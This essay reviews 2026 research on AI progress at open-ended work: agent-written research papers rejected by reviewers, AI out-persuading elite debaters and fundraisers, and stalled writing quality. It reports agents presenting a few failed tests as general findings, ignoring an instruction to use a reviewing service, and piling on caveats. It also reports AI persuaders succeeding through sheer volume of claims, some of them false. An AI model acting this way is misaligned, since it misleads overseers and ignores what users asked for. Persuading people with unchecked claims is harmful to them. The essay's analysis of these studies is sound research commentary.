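For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for processors. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

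The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck. The agents' initial hypotheses were also good and resembled those the authors had started with. But the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote up the failures as findings. One reviewer called the leap from a few failed attempts to a general negative conclusion "highly non-scientific".

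The writing was also poor. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions inscrutable and had the agents rewrite them for readability. Even after the rewrite, a reviewer described one paper as "dense and heavily hedged".

These results only partly fit the ceiling view, which predicts success at checkable work and failure at the rest, because some of the failures were on requirements that a program could check. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one ignored an instruction to use a paid reviewing service. A missing training signal for research taste can't explain why an agent exceeded a page limit, so some of the failures came from poor management of a long project.

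The agents also had AI reviewers available throughout. One reviewed the drafts fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but it listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may judge research better than they produce it, in which case developers could train on those judgments. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Giving the same AI reviewers the original authors' papers, with the names removed, would help show whether they can tell good papers from bad ones or tend to reject whatever they read.

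Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from a quirk of one model or its software, but two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The experiment was done at a single point in time, so it can't measure how quickly agents are improving at this work, if at all.

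### Why persuasion is different

Models do extremely well at persuasion, a task that has no answer key. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change British participants' minds about policy in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

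Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models' advantage was 6.0 points when the analysis used only AI conversations from the same study, as in the table below. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. In another condition, they restricted the AI to replies about as long and as slow as the debaters'.

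| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after practice | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI without restrictions | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

When restricted to human length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters who had practised. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the restrictions and about 12 with them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

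The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a fundraiser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results are not evidence against a ceiling on learning from human judgment. In most unverifiable tasks, the rating is a proxy for something else, such as whether an answer is right. In persuasion, changing the listener is the goal, so a participant's donation to the charity measures success directly. Longer messages that persuade people by making more claims are therefore an improvement at the task. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the feedback is grounded because it records a consequence.

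Participants' reactions stop being a good measure when the goal is more than immediate agreement. If the goal is better-informed opinions, accuracy matters, and the reactions hardly reflect it. If the goal is lasting agreement, most of the effect disappears. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

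### Partial progress behind a failing grade

Readers and reviewers often judge difficult work as either good enough or not, which can hide improvement. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 50%, the model meets seven on average and meets all 14 about once in 16,000 attempts. At 80%, it meets about 11 on average but still meets all 14 only 4% of the time. At 95%, it meets all 14 in 49% of attempts. Someone who records only complete successes would see almost no change for most of the improvement, then a sudden jump.

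In August 2026, an AI safety researcher looked for this pattern by asking 12 OpenAI models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce the same 2018 experiment. In that experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six in total. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

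Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. One of o1's attempts was the first to include a real search through possible moves. The programs from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent.

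The researcher also argues that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023, because models' attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had little to grade. If so, people may call research taste or fiction unverifiable as much because current models are weak at them as because of the nature of the work.

One objection is that this task was checkable all along. The researcher could write 14 requirements because someone had already done and published the experiment, and anyone could run the code. Nobody can write such a list for an undiscovered result or an unwritten novel. Choosing a task that models eventually solved also makes the earlier attempts look like steps towards success. On a task that models still cannot solve, the same partial scores might rise for a while and then stop.

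The argument is still a good reason not to infer a plateau from repeated failures. Before their main experiment, Kirgis and colleagues tried the same two research questions with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The resulting papers were so bad that the team never sent them to the authors. The later papers were better but were still rejected, so a record of acceptances alone would not have shown the improvement.

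### Weak signal, low priority or poor measurement

Progress on prose and research judgment has been much less visible than in mathematics, as Karpathy's account of verifiability predicts. The reason may be a limit on what raters can recognise, but laboratories may also have focused their effort elsewhere, or the measurements may be too poor to show improvement.

The case of GPT-5.2 is evidence that laboratories' priorities, rather than a limit on learning from human judgment, held back writing quality. Such a limit would make quality level off, but users complained that the newer model wrote worse than the older one. Raters had not become worse at recognising good prose in the meantime, and Altman attributed the decline to a decision about resources. Chakrabarty and colleagues' success in fine-tuning a model on novels also suggests that laboratories had passed up cheap improvements.

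Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?*, quotes a stronger claim by Jared Friedman of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Friedman writes that models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, that the rewards that improve their code "actively flatten voice and style", and that the large laboratories will always put coding first. He was inviting start-ups to compete with those laboratories, and he offers no measurements. His claim also combines two causes with different remedies. More work on writing should help if laboratories merely neglect it, but if training on code damages prose, they may have to separate the two or accept a compromise.

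Poor measurement makes this harder to judge. FrontierMath scores have a fixed scale from 0 to 100%, but story benchmarks often lack one. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains that Epoch stopped updating its record of a benchmark in which AI judges grade short stories because the benchmark had switched from marks out of 10 to ratings relative to other models. A model's rating could then change even if its stories stayed the same.

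Researchers should first measure progress better. They could give GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2, newer models and professional writers the same assignments, then have one group of experts score all the texts without knowing who wrote them. The human texts would provide a fixed standard, and separate scores for qualities such as coherence and originality would show whether models had improved on some but not others. If the newer models scored steadily higher, the apparent plateau would have been a failure of measurement.

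If they did not, a laboratory could look for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time. It could keep the same reward for writing and spend much more on training with it. If expert scores rose, that would suggest writing had been neglected. If the reward kept rising but experts saw no improvement, the reward would be at fault, and the laboratory could replace ordinary raters' labels with experts' judgments or a reward fitted to expert text. If progress then resumed, the limit would have come from the original raters rather than human judgment in general. To test Friedman's claim about code, the laboratory could vary the amount of coding practice while leaving the training on writing unchanged.

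If models stopped improving under every reward and experts could not agree on which of the best texts was better, that would be strong evidence for the ceiling view. If the experts still agreed, and preferred the same texts when they reread them months later, models would still have something to learn, and the laboratory would have to find a better way to train on it.
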